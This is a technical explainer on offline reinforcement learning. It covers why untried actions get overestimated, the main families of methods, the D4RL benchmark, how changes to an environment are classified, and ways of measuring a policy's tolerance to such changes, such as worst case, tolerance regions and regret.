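# Which environment changes offline-trained reinforcement learning policies tolerate

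## How a policy is learned from recorded data

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns how to act, step after step, from a numerical reward. Usually the program acts, observes the outcome and adjusts, often millions of times. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns without acting, from a fixed set of recorded experience such as a robot's old logs or a hospital's treatment histories. From these records it produces a policy, a rule that chooses an action based on what the agent observes. This approach is useful where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. But the environment in which the policy is used may no longer match the records, for example because the robot now carries a load or has a worn joint. How much change such a policy tolerates, and how to find out without testing every possible change, are open research questions. The answers depend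 partly on how the policy was learned from the data.

### The decision problem

Researchers describe the task as a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, define the process by six ingredients. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, they look like this:

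- The states $S$ are the possible positions and speeds of the body parts.
- The actions $A$ are the torques that the joint motors can apply. For a planar cheetah of this kind, *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) lists 17 numbers per observation and 6 per action.
- The transition function $T(s'|s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state. Here a physics simulator computes it from the body's mass, the damping of the joints (how strongly they resist motion), friction and gravity.
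- The starting distribution $d_0$ fixes how a run begins.
- The reward $r(s,a)$ pays for forward speed and charges a little for motor effort.
- The discount $\gamma$, a number usually just below 1, shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% of its face value.

The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards. A value function predicts returns: $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy from then on. Whoever knows the best achievable values $Q^*$ also has the best policy, which simply takes the highest-valued action in each state. These values satisfy an equation that links each state to the next:

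$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Many algorithms use the equation as a training rule. They compute the right-hand side with their current estimates and move the left-hand side towards it, so every estimate depends on other estimates.

The runner's mass and joint damping are constants in the transition function $T$. Doubling the mass creates a different Markov decision process with the same states, actions and reward, and values learned for the old process are not guaranteed to be correct in the new one.

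### Why untried actions look too good

An offline algorithm receives only a dataset of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and a next state. Another policy, called the behaviour policy, produced these transitions. To do better than the behaviour policy, the learned policy must sometimes act differently, so the algorithm has to estimate what would have happened if the behaviour policy had taken a different action in a given state. Levine and colleagues call such questions counterfactual queries.

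The training rule above handles such queries badly. It takes a maximum over all next actions, including actions that appear nowhere in the data, and training has never fitted the value estimates for those actions to an observed outcome. A small example with $\gamma = 0.9$ shows the problem. In state A the runner takes a step, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in state B. In B it can push, for a reward of 1, or lunge, which makes it fall, for a reward of −5. Either action ends the run. The data contain many pushes and no lunges. Suppose the estimate for lunging starts at 6.

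| | Estimate after offline training | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Push in B | 1 | 1 |
| Lunge in B | 6 | −5 |
| Step in A, then the best action in B | 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 |

The finished policy lunges. Its estimated return from A is 6.4, but its actual return is 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, worse than the 1.9 that the recorded behaviour earned. An online learner would lunge once, fall, lower its estimate for lunging from 6 to −5 and go back to pushing. Offline training never corrects that estimate, however long it runs, because no record updates it.

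The 6 is less contrived than it may seem. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, proved that when a table stores the values, learning from a fixed dataset leaves an unrecorded action at its initial value. A neural network instead extrapolates from actions it has data on, and the result can be arbitrarily wrong. Even if overestimates are no more likely than underestimates, taking the maximum favours the overestimates. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal odds. The highest estimate is then +1 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024. The training rule passes this error back to the values of earlier steps, discounting it by $\gamma$ each time and adding new errors.

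Fujimoto and colleagues isolated the effect by training two copies of one algorithm on the same growing pool of experience from a simulated one-legged hopper. One copy chose the actions that filled the pool, while the other only learned from it. The second copy did far worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019), Kumar, Tucker and colleagues trained soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, on recordings of an expert controlling HalfCheetah. The resulting policy earned negative returns while its estimated values were enormous, and more data of the same kind did not help. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, a 2025 paper on chemical process control, still describes the same overestimation and finds that the usual stabilising techniques from online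 learning reduce it only slightly.

### The main families of methods

Most remedies keep the policy, or the values it relies on, close to the recorded data. The simplest is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state. It avoids overestimating values because it doesn't estimate them. However, according to *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learned policy often cannot surpass the one that collected the data.

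Cloning also accumulates errors. Suppose the clone errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step on states like the recorded ones, over a run of $H$ steps. Levine and colleagues show that the best possible guarantee on the number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$, compared with $H\epsilon$ for a learner that can also collect correct answers in the states it reaches itself. With 1,000 steps and one error per 10,000 steps, the bounds are 100 and 0.1 mistakes, ignoring constant factors. A single error can put the runner in a posture absent from the data, where $\epsilon$ no longer applies, and it may never recover. A heavier body could put it in such a posture even if the clone made no error.

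Policy constraints allow improvement, but only among actions that resemble recorded ones. In Fujimoto and colleagues' Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), a generative model proposes several actions typical of the data for the current state, a second network adjusts each within a small range, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. This is close to cloning when there is a single proposal and no adjustment, but with unlimited proposals and adjustment it becomes ordinary value maximisation, which can choose actions unlike any in the data.

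Another approach, pessimism, leaves the policy freer but assigns low values to actions the dataset contains little about. In the example, any penalty above 5 on lunging would make the policy choose pushing again. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduce CQL, which adds a term to the training objective that lowers the values of actions the policy favours and raises the values of recorded actions. They prove that, with a large enough weight on this term, the estimated value of the policy is with high probability no higher than its true value. Pessimism can also make the policy miss good actions. If lunging had truly been worth 20, the penalty could have kept the policy from choosing it.

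Implicit Q-learning (IQL), introduced by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never computes the value of an unrecorded action during training. It replaces the maximum with an upper expectile over recorded actions only, which is a kind of average that gives high values more weight. If two equally frequent recorded actions are worth 0 and 1, the expectile at level $\tau$ is $\tau$, so 0.5 gives the plain average and 0.9 comes near the maximum. The policy is then trained to clone the recorded actions, with better actions counting for more. IQL remains a common base method, though *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) calls the choice of $\tau$ a key challenge when nobody can test the result online.

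Model-based methods learn the transition function and train the policy inside the learned model. *MOPO* (2020) subtracts a penalty from the reward, $r - \lambda u(s,a)$, where $u$ estimates how wrong the model may be and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. In practice, the estimate comes from an ensemble of networks fitted to the same dataset, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) has since applied the penalty to real robots.

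Sequence models do not use value functions. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) train a transformer, the architecture behind language models, to predict the next action from past states, past actions and the return still to come. At deployment, the user supplies a high desired return and the model generates actions that fit it. In *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that only the latest desired return matters for the prediction, and that dropping the earlier ones improves performance. Kostrikov and colleagues report that methods without multi-step value updates do very poorly where a good run has to combine pieces of several mediocre ones.

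These safeguards all address gaps in the data about one environment. CQL's lower bound applies to returns in the environment that produced the dataset, and MOPO's penalty is meant to grow where its model of that environment is unreliable. If the runner is made heavier, the policy's return can fall below CQL's bound even in states with plenty of data, because the same torque from the same posture produces less acceleration.

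### Testing in the environment that produced the data

The standard benchmark has the same limit. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, pair each dataset, typically a million steps, with a simulator in which the finished policy runs. For the "medium" HalfCheetah dataset they trained soft actor-critic online, stopped it early and recorded a million steps of the half-trained policy. The "random" dataset comes from an untrained network, and "medium-expert" mixes expert runs with weaker ones. A policy's score is

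$$100 \times \frac{\text{its return} - \text{return of random actions}}{\text{return of an expert} - \text{return of random actions}}$$

so that 0 matches random actions and 100 matches the expert. These are some of their original HalfCheetah results, averaged over three training runs:

| Dataset | Cloning | Soft actor-critic, offline | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.1 | 30.5 | 2.2 | 35.4 |
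| Medium | 36.1 | −4.3 | 40.7 | 44.4 |
| Medium-expert | 35.8 | 1.8 | 64.7 | 62.4 |

The unprotected algorithm performs worse than random actions when trained on the medium data, but it beats both cloning and BCQ by a wide margin on the random data. A likely reason is data coverage (which states and actions appear in the dataset, and how often), since erratic behaviour leaves fewer actions untried, while a policy kept close to that behaviour still performs badly.

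Fu and colleagues used simulators because tests on real systems are hard to standardise and estimates of a policy's return from logs alone were too unreliable. They also warned against tuning algorithms by running candidate policies in the test simulator, as earlier studies had done, because a user with only logs cannot do this. They set aside separate tasks for tuning instead.

D4RL is still in use, and *GoldenStart* (2026) calls it "an essential benchmark for evaluating the robustness and generalization" of offline algorithms. That is fair if robustness means coping with narrow, aimless or mediocre data, which is what the benchmark varies. Running the policy in the simulator also tests one real kind of generalisation, since the policy reaches states that the behaviour policy never visited. But the physics stays the same, so HalfCheetah has the same mass and joint damping in the test as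 in the recordings.

The score therefore estimates the expected return under one transition function. Two policies that choose identical actions in every state the runner can reach with its normal body will get the same score, even if they choose different actions everywhere else. With added mass, the runner may enter some of those other states, where one policy keeps it running and the other makes it fall. More runs with the normal body would not reveal this difference. Predicting the result for a heavier body requires either a trial with a heavier body or an argument that relates the two transition functions.

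## What counts as a change in the environment

Adding mass to the runner changes its transition function, but an environment can also differ from the recorded one because a joint sensor reads two degrees too high or because runs begin with the body upside down. Researchers also use "distribution shift" for problems that arise when nothing in the environment has changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) sorts these cases by which part of the interaction changed and when.

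### Five mechanisms that can change

Their starting point is a single step. The environment is in state $s$, the agent receives an observation $o$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment then moves to state $s'$ and yields a reward $r$. The observation appears separately because a robot usually gets sensor readings and not the state itself. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

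$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o|s)\,p(a|s,o)\,p(s'|s,a)\,p(r|s,a,s')$$

This factorization follows from the chain rule of probability and two assumptions: the next state is independent of the observation given the state and action, and the reward is independent of the observation given the state, action and next state. The factor $p(s)$ matters separately only at the start of a run, where it is the starting distribution $p(s_0)$, because every later state comes from an earlier transition.

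A separate mechanism generates each factor. For a robot vacuum cleaner whose policy comes from records of one flat, the mechanisms could change like this:

| Mechanism | Factor | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | $p(s_0)$ | The owner moves the charging dock to another room |
| Observation | $p(o \mid s)$ | Dust settles on the camera lens |
| Execution of the policy | $p(a \mid s,o)$ | The maker rounds the network's numbers to fit a cheaper chip, which alters some actions |
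| Transition dynamics | $p(s' \mid s,a)$ | The wheels wear smooth and slip on turns |
| Reward | $p(r \mid s,a,s')$ | The owner begins to care more about noise than about crumbs |

An environment change is a difference in at least one of these mechanisms between the nominal environment and the one where the policy runs. Execution is on the list, even though the chip belongs to the robot, because the policy is the trained rule, and the hardware that runs the rule can change while the rule stays the same. Further training changes the rule, so Wibowo and colleagues do not count it as a shift.

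Data that merely look different do not count as a change in the environment. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, the agent keeps meeting new states, but the dynamics stay the same. The dynamics would change if the obstacles started to move at random.

Their definition compares the joint distributions that a given policy produces, so a mechanism that changes only in situations the policy never meets causes no shift. A loose floorboard would count as a shift for a cleaner that enters the room, but not for one that never does. This is awkward when asking which policies tolerate which changes. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (Molineaux, Dannenhauer and Kildebeck, 2023) defines a change by the two environments alone, whatever any agent has experienced, so different agents can face the same change. That definition is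 more useful here because it lets us count a policy that never meets the floorboard as tolerating it.

The labels also depend on what the state includes. In driving, *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats weather and lighting as changes to the observation function. Wibowo and colleagues treat weather that stays constant through a run as part of the initial state, and lighting that changes during a run as dynamics. Both approaches are consistent, but "robust to observation changes" may mean robust to rain in one paper and robust to a tilted camera in another, so a paper that claims robustness has to name the actual change as well as the category.

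### Before deployment or during it

In what Wibowo and colleagues call the out-of-distribution regime, the change is already present when the policy starts, such as a load strapped to the runner before its first step. In their non-stationary regime, conditions change during the interaction, and a combined regime covers both. A joint that seizes halfway through a deployment would normally be a combined case for an offline policy, because the seized joint differs from both the training recordings and the first half of the deployment.

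Any of the five mechanisms can change at either time, and the timing of a change is separate from whether the policy responds to it. A policy with memory may detect the load and adjust its gait within a run, but Wibowo and colleagues still classify the experiment as out-of-distribution if the load was there from the start and the trained parameters stay fixed.

### Three other problems with the same name

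A change in the environment is most often confused with a policy reaching states that the behaviour policy never visited, which can happen in an unchanged environment. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters by training IQL policies offline on six D4RL tasks and then continuing to train them online. During training, they compared each policy's actions with those of a near-optimal expert on three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the policy itself reached.

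In many of the tasks, the error on states the policy reached itself fell while the other two errors stayed flat. That error was also the best predictor of performance. Park and colleagues concluded that the offline methods of the time often already produced policies that did well on states like the recorded ones but fell short on the states they encountered when running. They acknowledge that distance from an expert's actions does not always track performance. They also found that datasets with wider coverage generally gave better policies, even when the recorded actions were worse.

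All of this happened with the physics, sensors and reward unchanged. A heavier body can also make a policy stray, but that problem needs a different remedy. More varied recordings of the normal body fill gaps in coverage but do not show how the heavier body responds to a given torque.

Robustness can also mean tolerance of corrupted training data. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) simulates corruption by shifting each state coordinate in a fraction of the recorded transitions by a random amount, scaled to that coordinate's spread in the dataset. In a toy maze, the fraction was one half. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) addresses such corruption by steering training towards solutions that still work well after small parameter changes. *ADG* (2025), which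 repairs damaged datasets before training, classifies earlier work of this kind as "training-time robustness". A method that learns well from damaged records may still produce a policy that fails when the same noise appears in the robot's sensors during deployment.

The records may also be accurate but come from several environments. An engineer with few logs from a real robot might add many from an imperfect simulator. In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) distinguish train-time robustness, the ability to learn from such a mixture, from test-time robustness, the ability to cope when the real robot later wears out.

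Researchers tested whether a method that can learn from mismatched data also tolerates changes at deployment. They trained a method designed for mixed data on expert recordings of the standard simulated hopper, plus a million steps from a hopper with restricted joints, then changed the hopper's joints at test time. Performance fell by 40.9% under a medium change and 72.4% under a hard one, and it fell further when they kept only a tenth of the standard hopper's data. The test covered only one method on one robot, but it shows that the ability to learn from mismatched data does not guarantee tolerance of a changed deployment.

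### A weakened motor

Some changes fit more than one of the five mechanisms. Suppose a worn motor delivers only a fraction $k$ of the torque that the policy commands. *FT-WBC* (2026), a paper on legged robots that also handle objects, models weakened motors in this way, with $k$ between 0 and 1. The body responds to delivered torque exactly as before, so the new dynamics $P'$ follow from the old ones:

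$$P'(s'|s,a) = P(s'|s,ka)$$

The left side describes an unchanged action in a changed environment, and the right side describes a changed action in the old environment. A policy $\pi$ moves the weak robot exactly as $k\pi$ would move the healthy one.

Wibowo and colleagues would call this fault a change of dynamics. They classify noise added to a policy's output that way because they take $a$ to be the action before the noise. But elsewhere they describe the execution factor as the distribution of the executed action. If $a$ meant the delivered torque, the fault would be a change in the execution factor instead.

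*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) explains why the choice of boundary between agent and environment is arbitrary. If a program shrinks video game screens before a network sees them, the shrinking can be counted as part of the agent or part of the environment. The optimal value function generally differs between the two descriptions, but many learning algorithms behave identically under both. Similarly, when the motor is commanded to deliver 0.8 and delivers 0.4, the action is 0.8 in one description and 0.4 in the other. Either boundary is acceptable as long as everyone uses the same one.

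Whether a policy can compensate does not depend on the bookkeeping. To deliver the torque $\pi(s)$, it must command $\pi(s)/k$, which gives

$$P'\big(s'\,\big|\,s,\pi(s)/k\big) = P\big(s'\,\big|\,s,\pi(s)\big)$$

and restores the original motion. If commands can't exceed $a_{\max}$ in size, this works only where $|\pi(s)| \le k\,a_{\max}$. With $a_{\max}=1$ and $k=0.5$, a needed torque of 0.4 requires a command of 0.8, which is allowed. A needed torque of 0.7 would require 1.4, which isn't. A run keeps its original motion only if every state along it satisfies the condition.

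The policy can compensate within the limit, but only if it knows $k$ or infers it from how the body moves, and recordings of a healthy robot contain no examples of either. The reward may also drop. If it includes a penalty proportional to the square of the commanded torque, doubling every command quadruples that penalty even though the body moves as before.

"Half strength" can also mean a lower maximum torque with smaller torques unchanged, as in *Higher-Order Morphology Priors for Quadruped Reinforcement Learning Under Actuator Degradation* (You, Shamsi and colleagues, 2026). With the maximum halved to 0.5, a command of 0.4 still delivers 0.4, but a command of 0.7 delivers 0.5. The motor can produce torques from −0.5 to 0.5 in both this capped model and the proportional one. But a policy that doesn't adjust gets the wrong torque from every nonzero command in the proportional model, and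 only from commands outside that range in the capped one. The cap might therefore have no effect on a gentle gait.

When a movement would take a joint beyond its range, other joints have to compensate. You et al. point out that the position of a four-legged robot's foot depends on all three joints of the leg. Other joints also have to compensate for a locked joint, which *FT-WBC* defines separately, by confining the commanded angle to within 0.05 radians of a set value. Many different commands to that joint then have the same effect, so correcting its command can't restore the lost movement.

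### A drifting sensor

When only the sensors change, the body's physics stay the same but the policy receives wrong information about the body. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) models this by giving the policy $\nu(s)$ in place of the true state $s$, which is unchanged. With a constant offset, $\nu(s) = s + b$, the policy takes the action meant for $s + b$. A policy given $b$ could subtract it, and torque limits would not restrict this correction.

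Real sensors rarely hold one offset for good. *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (2026) models gradual drift through the matrix $C$ that turns the state into a measurement:

$$C(t) = C_0 + \big(1 - e^{-(t-t_s)/\tau_c}\big)\,\Delta C$$

Drift starts at time $t_s$ and approaches the full error $\Delta C$ at a speed set by $\tau_c$. With the paper's value $\tau_c = 80$, the error reaches 63% of its final size after 80 steps and 95% after 240.

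Training with random sensor noise does not prepare a policy for a steady offset. Averaging 100 readings reduces the standard deviation of independent errors from 5 cm to 0.5 cm, but leaves a steady 5 cm offset unchanged. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026), which put dance routines on a humanoid robot, reports that a policy trained with zero-mean noise kept relying on its estimate of absolute position. On the real robot that estimate drifted, and the policy steered towards the false position, which led to sideways drift and falls.

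Whether sensor drift counts as a change in the environment depends on the recordings. By the moving-obstacle argument, drift that follows the same rule in the recordings and in deployment is not a change, because the state can include the current offset, and its growth is then ordinary dynamics. If the recordings come only from freshly calibrated sensors, the same drift is a change. A long deployment can easily go beyond what was recorded. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (2026), a survey of AI models running on robots, notes that sensors, motors and contact with surfaces all alter over a deployment, contrary to what offline training assumes. For motion sensors, it names temperature and vibration as causes.

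### Changes that cancel out

Two changes in an environment can cancel out in what the agent observes. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. Later it starts on the left with probability 0.3, and the camera shows a mirror image. The agent sees "left" 70% of the time in both cases, even though both the starting distribution and the camera have changed. The joint probability of being on the left and seeing "left" has dropped from 0.7 to 0. Wibowo and colleagues argue that such changes can cancel only when part of the interaction is hidden, never in the full joint distribution. In this example, the changes may become detectable as soon as the agent moves, because the mirrored picture shifts the wrong way.

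A change can satisfy the definition and still be harmless. If a motor drops to half strength and a technician installs an amplifier that doubles every command sent to it, both the dynamics and the execution have changed, but the body moves as before.

A policy's actions do not always reveal a hidden difference between environments. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (2026) calls two environments equivalent relative to a behaviour policy if every history the policy can generate has the same likelihood in both. If the recorded vacuum cleaner never reversed, its logs fit a working reverse gear and a broken one equally well, and more logs from the same behaviour policy would not help. The difference will appear in deployment if the learned policy reverses.

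Some environments differ in ways an agent can't detect, whatever actions it takes. *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* (2026) constructs processes with different hidden dynamics that produce the same distribution of observations under every sequence of actions. If the reward depends only on observations and actions, any policy that acts on what it observes earns the same expected reward in both environments, so the difference has no practical effect. If the reward depends on something unobserved, such as the dirt that a cleaning robot without a dirt sensor leaves on the floor, performance can drop without any detectable change in the robot's data.

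### Indexing environments by a context

To study many changes at once, researchers need a way to name each version of an environment. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, introduced the usual one. A context $c$ is a set of parameters, and a function $\mathcal{M}$ assigns a decision process to each context:

$$\mathcal{M}(c) = \big(S, A, p^c(s'|s,a), r^c(s), p^c(s_0)\big)$$

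All versions share the states $S$ and actions $A$, while dynamics, reward and starting distribution may vary with $c$. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* lets the observation function vary too. For the runner, $c$ could list body mass, joint damping and motor strength relative to normal. The nominal environment is then $(1, 1, 1)$, and $(2, 1, 0.5)$ is a runner with twice the mass and half-strength motors. A policy's expected return becomes a function of $c$. (The name is easy to confuse with the "contextual decision process" of *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016), where the context is whatever the agent observes at each step.)

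One could instead include mass in the state. Hallak and colleagues advise against this for anything constant within a run, because a run that begins at one mass never reaches a state with another, so the state space would split into disconnected pieces. Keeping the context separate also makes it clear that one number, the mass, alters the transitions in every state. In the standard definition, the context stays fixed for a whole run, which fits a load carried from the start but not a joint that seizes midway. *Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Discrete Markovian Context Evolution* (2022) covers that case by letting the context change at random from step to step.

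Mass, damping and friction are natural parameters because nearby values describe similar environments. If a policy works at masses 1.0 and 1.4, it will probably work at 1.2. Other contexts have no such order. *FT-WBC* labels each joint 0 for normal, 1 for locked and 2 for weakened, but a locked joint is not halfway between a normal and a weakened one. Only the strength $k$ of a weakened joint varies along a scale.

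Differences between game levels are often even harder to measure or control. In Procgen, a collection of video games with computer-generated levels, the context is a random seed, the number the program uses to build a level. Level 17 is no more similar to level 16 than to level 5,000. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023) calls this process "both uncontrollable and unobservable", since a researcher can pick a seed but cannot request a level with, say, one more obstacle. The survey found seed-based generation in 21 of the 55 test environments it catalogued, and some of those 21 also have adjustable parameters.

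Changes to the rules may not even have a list of possible values. *NovGrid* (2022), a grid world for testing responses to novelty, includes new classes of objects and new preconditions for actions, such as a door that now needs two keys. *NovPhy* (2023) uses a hierarchy of novelties that covers objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals and events. Molineaux and colleagues write out an environment's rules in a formal language, so a change is an edit to the rules of the dynamics, or to the generator that produces starting situations and the measure of success. This makes a change precise and repeatable but doesn't measure its size, since editing a single line might recolour a door or reverse gravity. Researchers can search along a scale of masses to find where a policy stops working, but with rule edits they must first decide which edits count as close to one another.

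## What it means for a policy to tolerate a change

Let $J(\pi;c)$ denote the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in context $c$. If only the runner's mass varies, $J$ is a curve of return against mass. To judge which of two policies tolerates added mass better, researchers have to compare their curves, and the common ways of doing so can give different answers.

### Average, worst case and threshold

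Three definitions cover most of the literature:

- The average return over a distribution $p$ of contexts is $\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}[J(\pi;c)]$. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, a 2025 paper on policies for unseen contexts, sets this as its goal.
- The worst return over a set $U$ of contexts is $\min_{c\in U} J(\pi;c)$. Worst-case training, which has its own theorems, tries to maximise it.
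- The tolerance region for a threshold $\tau$ is $T_\tau(\pi)=\{c : J(\pi;c)\ge\tau\}$, the set of contexts in which the policy still performs well enough.

The tolerance region has a precedent in planning for floods and water shortages. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) describes a "domain criterion" that rates a plan by the volume of possible futures in which it meets a threshold. Planners often approximate this volume by the fraction of tested scenarios in which the plan meets the threshold.

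The following returns are invented. They describe three policies for the runner at five body masses, all equally likely, with a threshold of 60.

| Mass relative to normal | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 110 | 65 | 65 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 60 | 65 |
| 2.0 | 90 | 55 | 65 |
| 2.5 | 30 | 50 | 65 |
| 3.0 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| **Average return** | **70** | 56 | 54 |
| **Worst return** | 20 | **50** | 10 |
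| **Masses tolerated** | 3 | 2 | **4** |

A has the best average, B the best worst case and C the largest tolerance region. These rankings also depend on $p$, $U$ and $\tau$. If half of all runners had mass 3.0 and the other masses were equally common, B would have a higher average than A, 53.75 to 51.25. Without mass 3.0 in the set, C would have the best worst case. B would have the largest region at a threshold of 50, and A would at a threshold of 80.

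Two of the definitions are linked, because the worst return over $U$ is at least $\tau$ exactly when $U$ lies inside $T_\tau(\pi)$. The region also shows which contexts cause failures. Comparing regions by size requires choosing a scale. The range from half to normal mass is as wide as the range from normal to double on a logarithmic scale, but only half as wide on a linear one. Tolerance can also be measured as the distance from the nominal context to the nearest failure, but McPhail and colleagues object that this describes only the neighbourhood of one reference point and assumes that uncertainty grows equally fast in every parameter.

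Real algorithms also rank differently on worst return than on average return. In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) trained policies online on five simulated robot tasks and tested them on a grid of three physical parameters per task (for HalfCheetah, friction, torso mass and thigh mass). They scaled the scores so that TD3, a standard algorithm trained only in the nominal physics, got 0, and M2TD3, which trains against an adversary that picks the parameters, got 1. Domain randomization, which redraws the parameters at random before each training episode (one attempt at the task), scored 0.52 on worst return, below M2TD3, but 1.68 on average return, above it.

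RARL trains a policy while an adversary pushes the robot. On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, its worst returns were higher than TD3's, but its average returns were lower. Each score is an average over ten training runs, which often varied too much to draw firm conclusions about individual tasks.

### Absolute return or the gap to the best possible

All three definitions can use either the return itself or its distance from what was achievable. Suppose a policy earns 60 with a heavy load, where the best possible policy would earn 65. It also earns 60 on ice, where the best possible policy would earn 120. (These numbers are invented too.) With a threshold of 50, the policy tolerates both changes. Its regret, defined as

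$$\text{Regret}(\pi;c)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi';c)-J(\pi;c),$$

is 5 with the load and 60 on ice. A better policy could gain almost nothing with the load but could double the return on ice.

The right measure depends on the decision. Deciding whether the robot can do a job requires the absolute return, while deciding whether to retrain it requires the regret. McPhail and colleagues similarly recommend thresholds for hard requirements, such as meeting a city's water demand, and regret when the concern is building more than necessary.

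Even with regret as the measure, we still have to choose how to combine it across contexts. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) ranks climate policies by their largest regret and by their mean regret across models. The two rankings give similar results until 2050, then differ on when emissions should become net negative. In reinforcement learning, *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) aims for a policy that is optimal up to an error $\epsilon$ over a whole set of contexts.

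*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which judging policies by their worst return leads to a poor choice. One policy earns 0 in both of two environments. Another policy earns 100 in the first environment and −1 in the second, where the best possible return is 0. The first policy has the higher worst return, but its largest regret, the gap between its return and the best possible return, is 100, compared with 1 for the second policy.

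They also prove a more general result. Suppose the returns for success and failure are far apart compared with the variation within each group, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Then any policy that minimizes maximum regret also succeeds wherever success is possible.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) points out that if every policy must have high regret in some environment, minimising the maximum regret gives no reason to improve in the others. For example, if a regret of 50 is unavoidable in one maze, a policy with a regret of 40 in every other maze does as well by this criterion as one with a regret of 0 in them.

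The best achievable return is also usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues use a second trained agent's return instead, which understates the regret if that agent is far from optimal.

It takes less work to compare the policy's performance with its own performance before the change. Qiao and colleagues made this comparison when they measured how far performance fell on the altered hopper. But a policy that acts at random may show no drop when the environment changes, because it already performed poorly. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends reporting the drop in addition to performance in the new environment.

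### When no policy could succeed

Some changes make the task impossible. A knee motor that produces at most 20 newton-metres can't hold up more than about 10 kg at a horizontal distance of 0.2 metres. If a robot's gait requires that posture, the robot will collapse under 11 kg. With a policy that keeps the leg straighter, the distance is shorter and the robot might still walk, but at some greater weight every policy fails.

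Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, call a context feasible if at least one policy can reach a required return there. With the threshold $\tau$ as that requirement, the feasible set is

$$F_\tau=\{c : \max_{\pi'}J(\pi';c)\ge\tau\}.$$

Every policy's tolerance region lies inside the feasible set $F_\tau$. If a policy fails inside this set, some other policy would have succeeded. No policy can succeed outside it, so a failure there shows a limit of the robot, which matters to its owner but does not count against the policy. Regret can be misleading here, because it can be small even when the robot can't do its job. For example, if the best possible return for an overloaded robot is 3 and the policy earns 2, the regret is only 1, but both returns are too low for the task.

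Impossible contexts can also make the worst return useless for comparing policies. In McPhail and colleagues' study of 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply under 125 scenarios, many plans had 0% reliability in their worst scenario, so they tied when ranked by worst case. Rankings by average and by worst case agreed on only 41% of pairs of plans, compared with 90% to 100% in the study's other two cases.

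Lanier and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to fetch a bowl from one of three cabinets, one of them locked, and is penalised for a failed attempt. If the worst case includes the bowl being in the locked cabinet, the best worst-case behaviour is never to try. Excluding impossible contexts removes this problem, but it is generally not known which contexts are feasible. Finding a successful policy proves that a context is feasible, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is impossible, because the search may have been too weak.

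### A trained policy or a training method

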